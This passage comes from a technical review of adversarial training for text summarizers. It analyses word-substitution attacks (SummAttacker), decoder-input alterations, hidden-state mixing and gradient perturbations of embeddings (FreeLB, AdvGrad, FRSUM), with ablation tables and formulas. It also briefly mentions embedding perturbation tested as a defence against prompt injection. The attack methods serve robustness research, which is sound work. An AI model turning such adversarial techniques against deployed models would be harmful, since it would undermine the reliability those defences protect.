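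Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, made the missing comparison between successful and failed attacks, using a classifier of film reviews. With one automated attack, the replacement words were typically about 4.1 times rarer than the originals when the attack succeeded and 4.5 times rarer when it failed. With another, they were about 12 times rarer in both cases. Across all the attacks, the difference in frequency did not vary significantly between successes and failures. The fourfold difference in Chen and colleagues' cases could therefore be a general feature of the attack rather than the cause of the damage.

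Still, rare wording seems to cause some errors. Lu and colleagues replaced words in film reviews at random, without selecting harmful changes. A classifier did worse when the replacements made the wording rarer than when they made it more common. The rarity of word pairs matters too. In one attacked review, "impressed" became "stunning", which was more frequent in the training data, but the resulting phrase "be stunning by" contained two word pairs that never occurred there.

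Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of synonym embeddings, giving more weight either to synonyms that raised the loss or to rarer ones. On film reviews, average accuracy under attack rose from 10.7% to 68.2% with weighting by loss, 67.8% with weighting by word frequency, and 69.3% with weighting by the frequency of word pairs. Clean accuracy fell in every case. For BERT, it fell from 94.1% to 92.9% with weighting by loss and to 93.3% with weighting by word pairs. Exposure to unusual wording may therefore account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, at least for classifiers.

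Chen and colleagues report that SummAttacker raised the ratio of uncommon to common words in the training documents by 30%, which they say "directly verifies" their assumption. This increase confirms that the attack adds rare words, but not that these words make the summarizer more robust. To test that, they would have to train another model on documents in which the same number of words were replaced with common synonyms.

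### Removing the attacked documents

Chen and colleagues also trained DASum without $\mathcal{L}_e$ and tested it on attacked Gigaword documents.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 35.23 | 15.64 | 32.52 | 87.33 | 22.37 |
| DASum without $\mathcal{L}_e$ | 36.71 | 18.17 | 34.01 | 88.61 | 25.76 |
| Full DASum | 38.15 | 18.53 | 35.31 | 88.90 | 28.17 |

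Removing this loss lowers ROUGE-1 by 1.44 points, about half of DASum's lead over ordinary BART. It lowers ROUGE-2 by only 0.36 points, an eighth of the lead. Of DASum's three added losses, $\mathcal{L}_e$ makes the largest difference to ROUGE-1. All three matter about equally for QuestEval, and removing any one of them lowers that score by 2.3 to 2.4 points.

The comparison may understate the value of attacked documents, because one of the remaining losses also uses them. That loss penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the original and attacked versions, and Chen and colleagues do not mention removing it together with $\mathcal{L}_e$. They also did not train a model with only $\mathcal{L}_o$ and $\mathcal{L}_e$, so the effect of the simplest defence alone is unknown.

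An experiment on attacked documents can't show how $\mathcal{L}_e$ affects clean scores. Removing $\mathcal{L}_e$ would lower the attacked score by 1.44 points if either the clean score fell by that much or the drop under attack grew by that much, with the other unchanged.

SummAttacker produced both the training documents and the test documents. Ivgi and Berant found that training against one synonym search also helped against others, but those attacks all chose from the same set of synonyms. Protection may not extend to other kinds of change. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a study of models that rate texts, found that training against word swaps did not reliably protect the models from inserted content.

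### Random noise, random synonyms and back-translation

Ordinary augmentation alters training documents without using the summarizer to choose the changes. Adding random noise takes the least computation. In *BLISS*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of noise on CNN/DailyMail, using a small network trained from scratch. Without augmentation, the network scored 40.1 in ROUGE-1 on clean documents. Shuffling nearby words left the score at 40.1, and replacing 10% of the words with a placeholder gave 40.0. Deleting 10% of the words gave 40.4, and replacing words in both documents and summaries with others from the vocabulary gave 40.6.

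Noise of this kind barely lowered scores on clean inputs, but most of the gains were small. It may help BART even less, since BART's pre-training already included masked words and shuffled sentences. Random deletion can remove a "not" or a name that the reference summary depends on.

Replacing words with random synonyms is closer to an attack, and Ivgi and Berant's results suggest that it can rival training on attacked copies. Adding one randomly altered copy of each film review raised accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 50.3%, compared with 54.3% for one attacked copy. Twelve random copies raised it to 60.1% and took about a fifth of the training time of the attacked copies. On yes/no questions, one random copy was much less useful than one attacked copy (52.2% against 62.3%), but twelve were slightly better (63.0%). Chen and colleagues did not compare DASum with a model trained on random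 synonyms, so it is unclear whether SummAttacker's more selective replacements improved robustness enough to justify the extra computation.

Back-translation paraphrases a document by translating it into another language with one model and back with a second. This can change sentence structure as well as single words. The method needs no access to the summarizer, but it doesn't target the words that the summary depends on, and a mistranslated name or number would conflict with the reference summary. Translation models also tend to choose common wording, so back-translation probably makes the training documents more diverse without adding many rare words. Comparing a summarizer trained on back-translated documents with one trained on the same number of attacked documents would therefore help show which of Chen and colleagues' two diagnoses is right.

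## Altered decoder inputs and mixed hidden states

Adding attacked documents to the training data exposes the encoder to unusual wording, but the decoder still receives the preceding words of the reference summary at every step. Some training methods therefore also alter the decoder input or mix the hidden states computed from it.

### How one wrong word affects the rest

Once BART had placed the Hangzhou internet court in South Korea, it predicted every later word of the summary with "South Korea" in its input. In ordinary fine-tuning, the decoder never has to continue from its own errors because it receives only tokens from the reference summary. This practice is called teacher forcing, and the resulting mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

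Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on the damage. Let $\delta$ be a model's average error per token when all the preceding tokens are correct, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. Then

$$T\delta \;\le\; \text{total error} \;\le\; T^2\delta .$$

The lower limit applies if a mistake doesn't affect later tokens, and the upper limit is the worst case, in which the error grows at every step. For a 56-token summary (the CNN/DailyMail average) with an error of 0.01 per token, the limits are 0.56 and about 31.

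Arora and colleagues then had GPT-2, an early language model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They report that the total error grew almost quadratically with length but stayed much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, which is 500 times as high for a 500-token text. The error was 61% above the lower limit when GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, and 70% above it with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations. This percentage grew roughly in proportion to length, so if summaries behaved the same way, accumulation would add only about 8% to the error in a 56-token summary. This rough estimate leaves out attacks. Chen and colleagues argue that accumulation can be more severe under attack, which is plausible because an attack makes a first mistake more likely.

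*R-TeaFor* (Lin and Cheng, 2022) measured how often BART predicted the right token at each position of an XSum summary. Accuracy stayed about the same from beginning to end when the decoder was given reference tokens, but fell as the summary went on when it was given BART's own tokens. Some of this drop may not be error. If "right" means matching the reference at the same position, a correct summary in different words also stops matching after the first difference.

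Much newer models have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had large language models carry out long series of simple steps and found that a model's past errors led to more errors. Keeping only the most recent steps in the input helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes this work, larger models were affected too, but the problem disappeared when the models used a "thinking" mode, reasoning at length before answering.

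### Replacing words in the decoder input

Cheng and colleagues attacked both the encoder and decoder inputs of a translation model during training. They first replaced some words of the source sentence $x$ to get $x'$. They then replaced words in the decoder input $z$, the reference translation shifted by one position, to get $z'$.

The positions to change in $z$ depend on attention. If $M_{ij}$ is the attention between source word $i$ and target word $j$, and $C$ is the set of source words that the attack changed, the chance of picking position $j$ is

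$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} M_{ij}}{\sum_{k} \sum_{i \in C} M_{ik}} .$$

Suppose the attack changed one source word, and four target words have attention weights of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on it. The weights sum to 1.2, so the method picks the second target word with probability 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. This is the word the model is most likely to get wrong when the source word changes.

For each chosen position, Cheng and colleagues averaged the predictions of a target-language model and the translation model itself, and kept the ten most probable words. They replaced the original word with the candidate whose embedding differed from it in the direction that most raised the loss on $x'$. They then trained the model on $-\log P(y \mid x', z'; \theta)$, so it had to produce the correct translation from an altered source and altered preceding words. In the best Chinese-to-English setting, they changed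 a quarter of the source words and half of the decoder input. Creating both sets of changes added at most 20% to training time.

Cheng and colleagues tested each part separately. They trained all four models with two additional language-model losses. The BLEU scores below are for unaltered Chinese sentences.

| Source words altered in training | Decoder input altered in training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
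| No | No | 45.08 |
| Yes | No | 45.23 |
| No | Yes | 46.26 |
| Yes | Yes | 46.95 |

Altering only the source added 0.15 points, while altering only the decoder input added 1.18. Together they added 1.87, which is more than the sum of the two, so each seems to make the other more useful. (The paper's text gives 1.87 as the cost of removing the decoder part. That is the cost of removing both parts. Removing the decoder part alone costs 1.72.)

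In the third row, Cheng and colleagues randomly chose which positions in the decoder input to change, because the source had no changed words to guide the choice. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on linking the decoder changes to the source changes. Altering the decoder input also compensated for too strong an attack on the source. Changing half of the source words but none of the decoder input gave 44.25, below the 44.59 of ordinary training. Changing half of the decoder input as well raised the score to 45.39.

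These scores show that altered decoder inputs can improve translations of ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on noisy sentences, so the scores do not measure how much the decoder part contributes to robustness.

### Pseudo decoder inputs

Cheng and colleagues use real words as replacements, chosen to raise the loss. Another group of methods uses the model's own predictions. The oldest is scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015. At each training step, it gives the decoder either the reference word or the word the model just predicted, and it uses predicted words more often as training continues.

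A transformer such as BART processes all positions of the reference summary at once in training, so its own predictions are not available when it starts. *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) solves this by running the decoder twice. The first pass uses the reference tokens and yields a prediction for every position. The second uses a mixture of reference tokens and predictions, and the loss comes from this pass.

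They also compared ways of turning a prediction into a decoder input. The simplest is to take the embedding of the most probable word. On German-to-English translation, this cut the BLEU score from 29.62 to 20.57. A weighted average of the embeddings of the five most probable words scored 29.42. On Japanese to English, the single word scored 15.13 and the average 20.24, against 19.46 for ordinary training. The averages did far better than single words, but they beat ordinary training in only one of the two languages. (Mihaylova and Martins took the idea of averaging from a 2017 paper by Kartik Goyal, Chris Dyer and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick.)

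Xie, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Target-Side Input Augmentation for Sequence to Sequence Generation*, turned these averages into a form of data augmentation and tested it on dialogue, translation and summarization. Chen and colleagues call the method SSTIA and use it as their main competitor. DASum computes its pseudo decoder inputs in the same way:

$$\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l_t}{T}\right) W .$$

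Here $T$ is the temperature, no longer a length. The vector $l_t$ holds the logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives every word in the vocabulary at step $t$. Dividing them by $T$ and applying softmax turns them into probabilities. $W$ is the embedding matrix, with one row per word. Multiplying the probabilities by $W$ gives an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first word has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. At a temperature of 0.1, the logits become 20, 10 and 0, and the first word has almost all of the probability.

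| Word | Embedding | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attorney | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.99995 |
| lawyer | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | 0.00005 |
| barrister | (2.3, 1.4) | 0 | 0.090 | Almost 0 |
| **Pseudo input** | | | (1.78, 1.04) | (2.00, 1.00) |

At the higher temperature, the pseudo input lies among the three embeddings and does not match any real word. At the lower temperature, it is almost the same as the embedding of "attorney".

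Chen and colleagues followed Xie and colleagues in using a temperature of 1 for Gigaword and 0.1 for CNN/DailyMail. On CNN/DailyMail, most pseudo inputs are therefore close to the single most probable word, and real blends occur only where two words have nearly equal logits. (With a difference of 0.1, the weights would be 73% and 27%.) Mihaylova and Martins tested averages that correspond to a temperature of 0.1, and these scored 29.25 on German, almost nine points more than the single word. This setting may therefore be less risky than their single-word results suggest. The two inputs should be similar at most positions, so something other than the lack of blending may have caused the low score for single words.

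Chen and colleagues call $\hat{y}_t$ a "virtual adversarial decoder input", but it is the decoder's best guess. The formula does not search for a high loss, so the input is not adversarial in the sense that applies to SummAttacker or to Cheng and colleagues' method. A gradient perturbation of the decoder's states would fit the name better. If the decoder gives the reference word a probability of 0.95, the pseudo input is almost the same as the real one. The input changes most where the model is unsure or wrong, and the alteration shrinks as the model gets better at predicting its training summaries.

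### Mixing at the embedding layer and at deeper layers

SSTIA mixes the pseudo inputs with the real ones before the first decoder layer. *SARCAT* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which extends the method by giving extra weight to words from the source text, describes the original version as a half-and-half mixture. Embedding lookup is linear, so mixing two embeddings gives the same result as mixing the probabilities first. In the example at a temperature of 1, if the real word is "attorney", the half-and-half mixture is the average of the three words' embeddings, weighted by probabilities of 0.83 for "attorney", 0.12 for "lawyer" and 0.05 for "barrister".

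DASum instead mixes hidden states at a decoder layer $k$ that it chooses at random:

$$\tilde{h}^k = \lambda h^k + (1 - \lambda)\,\hat{h}^k, \qquad \lambda = 0.7 .$$

The real decoder input produces the state $h^k$, and the pseudo input produces $\hat{h}^k$. The mixture is $0.7h^k + 0.3\hat{h}^k$, which always lies 30% of the way from the original state to the pseudo one. If $h^k$ is (1, −2) and $\hat{h}^k$ is (2, 0), the mixture is (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2, 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0) = (1.3, −1.4). The remaining layers continue from the mixture, and the decoder has to predict the original summary.

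Mixing at a deeper layer produces states that mixing embeddings cannot, because the layers are not linear. For example, a layer might apply a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs of 1 and −1 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, mixing first gives 0.4, which the function leaves unchanged. Applying the function first gives 1 and 0, which mix to 0.7. Chen and colleagues argue that deeper mixing adds variation in meaning, whereas SSTIA introduces only "low-level token variations".

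They did not train a version of DASum that mixes only embeddings, which would have tested this. The nearest comparison is between SSTIA and DASum without its direct loss on attacked documents. On attacked Gigaword sentences, SSTIA scored 36.55 in ROUGE-1 and 16.90 in ROUGE-2, while the reduced DASum scored 36.71 and 18.17. But the reduced DASum was also trained with spelling errors and a consistency loss that involves attacked documents, so its lead, which is tiny in ROUGE-1, may not come from the choice of layer.

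The loss for this part of DASum is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\log P(y \mid x, \hat{y}; \theta),$$

with the minus sign that Chen and colleagues again leave out. The document here is the original $x$, not the attacked $\hat{x}$. DASum therefore never has to predict the summary from an attacked document and altered decoder inputs at the same time, which was the combination that scored best for Cheng and colleagues. The altered states reflect the decoder's ordinary uncertainty about a clean document, and the method assumes that they resemble the states that an attack causes.

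Chen and colleagues named their technique "manifold softmix" after manifold mixup, a method for image classifiers introduced in *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018). Manifold mixup also mixes hidden states at a random layer, but the states come from two different examples, and it mixes their labels with the same weight. If a picture of a cat has weight 0.7 and a picture of a dog 0.3, the correct answer becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. This trains the classifier to change its answer gradually between examples. DASum mixes two versions of the same example and keeps the correct answer unchanged, so it trains the model to keep its answer the same.

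Because of this difference, results for manifold mixup do not apply to DASum. Even if they did, they would be weak evidence of robustness. Manifold mixup cut one network's error rate on a standard set of small images from 4.83% to 2.95%, and it helped against attacks that take a single gradient step. Verma and colleagues warn that this benefit is "not to be confused with full adversarial robustness".

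### Distances between clean and attacked states

To justify altering the decoder's states, Chen and colleagues ran BART on the original and attacked versions of 20 test cases and measured the Euclidean distance between the paired hidden states. The average distance was 1.8 in BART's first decoder layer and 2.5 in its last, compared with 1.9 in DASum's last layer.

Chen and colleagues cite the growth from 1.8 to 2.5 to support their concern about error accumulation. However, that growth is from one layer to another, whereas errors accumulate from word to word. A test of accumulation would compare the distance at the first word of the summary with the distance at the tenth. It would also have to use BART's generated summaries as the decoder input, because reference tokens contain no earlier mistakes to build on. Chen and colleagues do not specify which tokens they used.

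Distances in different layers are also hard to compare. If vectors in the last layer are 40% longer than those in the first, distances in the last layer will be about 40% larger even if the attack has the same relative effect. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between two unrelated documents in the same layer would solve this problem. The comparison between BART and DASum needs the same correction, because fine-tuning can change the length of the vectors. The averages come from only 20 cases, with no measure of their spread, so it is unclear how much they would vary in another sample.

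Suppose that DASum's states really are closer together. The last layer's states determine the output almost directly, because a single matrix multiplication turns them into logits. If $w_v$ is the row of that matrix for word $v$, and $h$ and $h'$ are the last-layer states for the clean and attacked documents, the change in the word's logit is

$$w_v \cdot (h' - h), \qquad \text{which is at most } \|w_v\| \, \|h' - h\| .$$

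Reducing the distance from 2.5 to 1.9 lowers this maximum by 24% if the matrix stays the same, so closer states limit how much an attack can change the next word. But this is nearly the same as observing that the predictions changed less, and it does not explain why.

Stable predictions can also be bad. A model that ignored the document would have a distance of zero but write useless summaries. Closeness helps only if the clean summary was good and the attack preserved the document's meaning. Replacing "wildfire" with "bonfire" changed the meaning, yet DASum's summary stayed the same.

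The distances also do not show that hidden-state mixing brought the states closer. DASum's training also includes attacked documents paired with the original summaries, and a penalty for differences between its outputs on the original and attacked versions. Either could reduce the distance without any change to the decoder input. Measuring the distance in a model trained without $\mathcal{L}_d$ would separate these effects, but Chen and colleagues report it only for BART and the full DASum.

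### Removing the altered decoder inputs

Chen and colleagues did train such a model and scored its summaries of attacked Gigaword sentences.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASum without $\mathcal{L}_d$ | 37.36 | 18.31 | 34.64 | 88.71 | 25.79 |
| Full DASum | 38.15 | 18.53 | 35.31 | 88.90 | 28.17 |
| Difference | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 2.38 |

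All five scores fell without $\mathcal{L}_d$. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.79 points, which is about a quarter of DASum's lead over ordinary BART and roughly half of the drop without $\mathcal{L}_e$, the loss on attacked documents. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the decoder part mattered more than the source part. But they used a different kind of alteration and scored translations of clean sentences, so the two results do not contradict each other.

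As with $\mathcal{L}_e$, the experiment may understate the effect, because the consistency loss also uses the altered decoder inputs. The fall in ROUGE could be partly due to chance, since Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

A more serious limitation is the choice of dataset. Gigaword summaries are headlines of about eight words, so errors have little room to accumulate. If the method works by preventing this accumulation, it should help more on CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries are much longer, but Chen and colleagues did not run the comparison there.

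### Why altered decoder inputs might help

Lin and Cheng tested whether realistic mistakes are the best training material for a decoder, using the smaller version of BART on XSum. They replaced some of the reference tokens in the decoder input and penalized the model for predicting differently with and without the replacements. On clean articles, ROUGE-1 rose from 41.37 with ordinary training to 42.42 when the replacements were the model's own predictions, 42.64 when they were random tokens, and 42.72 when they were a blank placeholder. The penalty made almost no difference without replacements (41.44). Since a summarizer never encounters placeholders in its own output, most of the gain cannot have come from practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which is the usual explanation.

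In an experiment with large language models, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) found that the choice of replacement does matter. For *Soft Teacher Forcing*, they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They mixed each real token's embedding with a pseudo input, much as SSTIA does, but drew the mixing weight at random from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on two collections of problems.

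| Decoder input in training | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens only | 44.70 | 14.44 |
| Real tokens plus random noise (best level for each test) | 45.55 | 14.44 |
| Pseudo inputs only | 44.70 | 13.12 |
| Real tokens mixed with the most probable token | 48.35 | 13.76 |
| Real tokens mixed with an average of the top five | 49.28 | 16.20 |

Random noise in the embeddings gave little or no improvement, and replacing the real tokens completely gave none. Mixing helped, and a weighted average worked best. On GSM8K, mixing improved all seven models that Fahes and colleagues tested, by 2.1 to 4.1 points, but training took 42% longer. A fixed weight, which DASum uses, did clearly worse than a random one.

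Still, these results fit the usual explanation poorly. Fahes and colleagues computed each pseudo input from correct preceding tokens. When they used earlier pseudo inputs instead, which is closer to how a model writes an answer, accuracy fell after a few steps. They suggest that fine-tuning works best when it stays close to the teacher forcing used in pre-training. They tested the method only on unaltered mathematics questions, so its effect on summaries and on attacked inputs is unknown.

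Another possibility is that altered decoder inputs make the model depend less on the preceding words and more on the source text. *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021) found this by tracing how much each input word contributed to a prediction. Scheduled sampling raised the German-to-English BLEU score from 34.08 to 34.65. But when given the correct preceding words at test time, the model scored only 29.84, compared with 35.96 after ordinary training. It had partly lost the ability to use a correct beginning. Korakakis and Vlachos reduced the damage by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for correct beginnings, which also raised the score without these supplied words to 35.19. DASum uses simpler safeguards. It keeps 70% of the original state in every mixture and continues to train on unaltered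 decoder inputs.

Greater reliance on the source is an advantage in translation, where the source is normally correct and the model's own output may not be. In summarization under attack, if one altered word has led to a wrong word in the summary, the rest of the document can still guide the decoder back to the right content. But a decoder that relies more on the document may also repeat its altered words more often. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much DASum relies on the document compared with BART.

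## Gradient perturbations of embeddings and hidden states

Searching for harmful word changes is slow because a document can contain "attorney" or "barrister" but nothing in between. Embeddings are continuous, so an algorithm can shift them by any amount in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If each word is one token, the embeddings of an average XSum article contain about 441,000 numbers (431 words × 1,024 dimensions), and a single backward pass computes the gradient for all of them.

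### What a perturbed embedding represents

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained text classifiers on perturbed embeddings. They pointed out that the main drawback is that a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word", so an attacker who can only submit text cannot produce it. They therefore proposed the method as a way to stabilize a classifier rather than as a defence.

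Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, call an attack on embeddings "strictly stronger" than an attack on text, because it can make changes that no edit to the text can produce. This is true only if the permitted change is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words; otherwise, the training does not cover word substitutions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, converted perturbed embeddings back into tokens and got the original tokens.

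Small perturbations can therefore protect against word changes only indirectly, by making the model's predictions change more gradually around each training document. The evidence from large language models is mixed. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 method that trained on perturbed embeddings and considerably improved robustness to attacks with real text, using a small fraction of the usual computation. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adding some attacks made of real tokens improves the results further. However, in *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried six versions of embedding perturbation as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model processes. None did better than training on a fixed set of text attacks.

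### The objective and one gradient step

Training with perturbations combines a minimization with a maximization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(e(x)+\delta,\, y;\, \theta\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of the document's embeddings $e(x)$ that most increases the loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average of that loss over the training examples. Here $\epsilon$ is a radius instead of a share of tokens, and $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

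Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so these methods approximate it with one or more gradient steps:

$$\delta' = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad g=\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(e(x)+\delta,\, y;\, \theta\big).$$

Dividing $g$ by its length leaves only its direction, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. If the result is longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. Otherwise, the projection leaves it unchanged.

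The invented embedding of "attorney" from the SummAttacker example is (2, 1), and the loss there rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the perturbation starts at zero, with a step size of 0.4 and a radius of 0.2, the first step gives (0.24, 0.32). Its length is 0.4, twice the radius, so projection halves it to (0.12, 0.16). The perturbed embedding is then (2.12, 1.16).

That point lies 40% of the way along the line from "attorney" to "barrister", which is at (2.3, 1.4), and the nearest real word is still "attorney". The estimated rise in the loss is 0.12 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the full substitution. So with this radius, the attack on the embedding is weaker than the attack on the text.

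If training makes all the embeddings longer, a perturbation of fixed radius becomes relatively smaller, and the model looks more robust without having improved. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, while Liu and colleagues kept the embeddings frozen.

Random noise is a much weaker substitute for the gradient step. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a small step in that direction barely changes the loss. In Miyato and colleagues' tests on film reviews, every model trained with gradient perturbations made fewer errors than every model trained with random ones.

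### FreeLB

Several small gradient steps usually find a more harmful perturbation than one large step, but each step needs its own forward and backward pass. The standard method uses these passes only to find the perturbation and trains the model only on the final perturbation.

FreeLB also uses the intermediate passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB starts from random noise, takes $K$ steps, averages the weight gradients from all $K$ passes and updates the weights once. This is similar to training on a batch $K$ times as large, in which each example appears with $K$ different perturbations, the first of which is only the random noise.

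Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. If those parts changed at each of the $K$ attack steps, every step would attack a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off for all $K$ steps. With this change, the median accuracy on a small test of textual entailment rose from 87.1% to 88.1%.

The FreeLB paper also reports how far the loss could rise within a small radius of each test example, using 2,000 gradient steps to search for the maximum. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. After the standard multi-step method it was 0.0128, about 20 times as high as after ordinary training, so training against perturbations does not always make a model more stable, even against perturbations of the same kind.

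These results come from classifiers. When Wu and colleagues applied FreeLB to BART, its clean scores barely changed.

### AdvGrad step by step

AdvGrad, the part of AdvSeq that perturbs embeddings, borrows FreeLB's reuse of backward passes but uses different losses. It also perturbs both the document and the decoder input, so the model has to cope with altered preceding words as well as an altered source. For each batch, the procedure is:

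```
draw random noise d_x (document) and d_y (decoder input)
loss_1 = -log P(y | x)
         + difference between predictions with and without the noise
backward pass on loss_1:
    save half of the gradient for the weights
    get the gradients for d_x and d_y
move d_x and d_y one step of 0.4 along their gradients
project each onto radius 0.2
loss_2 = difference between predictions with and without d_x and d_y
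backward pass on loss_2: add half of its gradient for the weights
update the weights once
```

The "difference" is a consistency loss, so the loss uses the reference summary only for the unperturbed document. In the full AdvSeq method, AdvSwap also uses the first backward pass to choose word replacements, and `loss_2` includes a corresponding term for the document with swapped words.

In the formula as Wu and colleagues print it, only the consistency term in `loss_1` depends on the noise. AdvGrad therefore optimizes perturbations to change the predictions as much as possible, whether or not they make the reference less likely. It needs a random start because, without noise, the two predictions would be identical, so their difference would be at its minimum and the gradient would be zero.

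However, the published settings cast doubt on how much the gradient matters. Each number in the starting noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Across the 441,000 numbers of an average XSum article, the noise has a length of about 3.8, almost ten times the gradient step of 0.4. Projection shortens the sum of the noise and the step to 0.2 but keeps its direction, so the final perturbation is mostly random, and its cosine with the gradient is only about 0.1. For the decoder input of a 23-word summary, the noise has a length of about 0.9, and the cosine is about 0.4.

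FreeLB avoids the problem by scaling its starting noise to fit within the radius. Wu and colleagues state that their limit applies to the whole sequence. If their code applied the step and limit to each token separately, the cosine would be about 0.9 and the gradient would dominate.

AdvGrad also approximates the two perturbations separately, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The worst change to the document may depend on how the decoder input changes, and a single gradient step misses this interaction. Both perturbations seem to help. Removing the one on the decoder side lowered ROUGE-L by 0.34 points, and removing the one on the document side lowered it by 0.11.

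### Which layer to perturb and how many steps to take

Wu and colleagues also moved the perturbation from the embeddings to the hidden states of deeper layers. They tested the even-numbered layers of BART's encoder and decoder, changing one at a time while the other's perturbation stayed on the embeddings. In both cases, ROUGE-L on XSum rose with depth until layer 8 of 12 and then fell. Their main results come from perturbing the embeddings, so they do not show AdvGrad's best performance.

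The score dropped sharply with perturbations at layer 12, the decoder's output. A change there directly alters the model's scores for possible next words, and no later layer can correct it using the document or the other summary tokens. Training against such changes therefore does little to prepare the lower layers for altered text.

The peak at layer 8 partly supports Chen and colleagues' argument that DASum benefits from altering deeper states and not just embeddings. It also suggests that choosing a layer at random, as DASum does, is not ideal if the last layer can be chosen. But Wu and colleagues do not mention adjusting the radius to the norm of the hidden states, so a radius of 0.2 may allow a relatively large change in one layer and a small one in another.

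A second gradient step on the decoder side raised ROUGE-L when the perturbation was at layers 0, 2 or 4, but made no difference or lowered the score at layers 6, 8 and 10. The first step already brings the perturbation to the full radius, so the second can only improve its direction. By the same arithmetic as before, the second step would raise the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient from about 0.4 to about 0.9 if the gradient kept its direction. A better-aligned perturbation may help at lower layers, where the rest of the network can still correct it, but be too disruptive at higher ones.

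### Time and memory

For each batch, AdvSeq takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses 1.7 times the GPU memory. The factor of four matches the number of forward passes, one for each version of the example: the original, one with random noise, one with gradient perturbations and one with swapped words. AdvSeq makes only two backward passes, but each covers two of these versions. AdvGrad by itself uses three of the versions, so it should take roughly three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

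This is expensive for a large training set, but far less so than the repeated word searches in Ivgi and Berant's experiments on classifiers.

### Perturbing the outputs of the encoder and decoder

Three other methods perturb the vectors that the encoder or decoder produces. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses perturbations to make a summarizer more likely to confuse names and numbers, then trains it to resist. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (Lee, Lee and Hwang, 2020) turns perturbed states into examples of good and bad summaries. *AdvSumm* uses perturbations to reduce bias.

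| Method | What it perturbs | Aim of the perturbation | Size | Training also uses a loss without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGrad | Embeddings of document and decoder input | Change the predictions | Total length up to 0.2 | Yes |
| FRSUM | Encoder output | Make the correct name or number less likely | Total length rising to 0.5 | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Decoder output | Create a bad summary and a good one | Steps of length 1.0 on XSum | Yes |
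| AdvSumm | Encoder output | Make the reference summary less likely | 0.01 for every number | No |

#### FRSUM

FRSUM picks a name or number from the reference summary and collects up to ten others from the document as wrong answers. In one example from the paper, the summary should continue with "Alan", but the model gives a higher probability to "Galib", which also appears in the document. FRSUM then computes the gradient of the loss on the correct name alone and moves the encoder output one step in the direction that makes this name less likely.

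It then applies a margin loss to the perturbed states. In simplified form, the loss for a correct name $s$ and a wrong one $s'$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \log P(s') - \log P(s) + \gamma\big).$$

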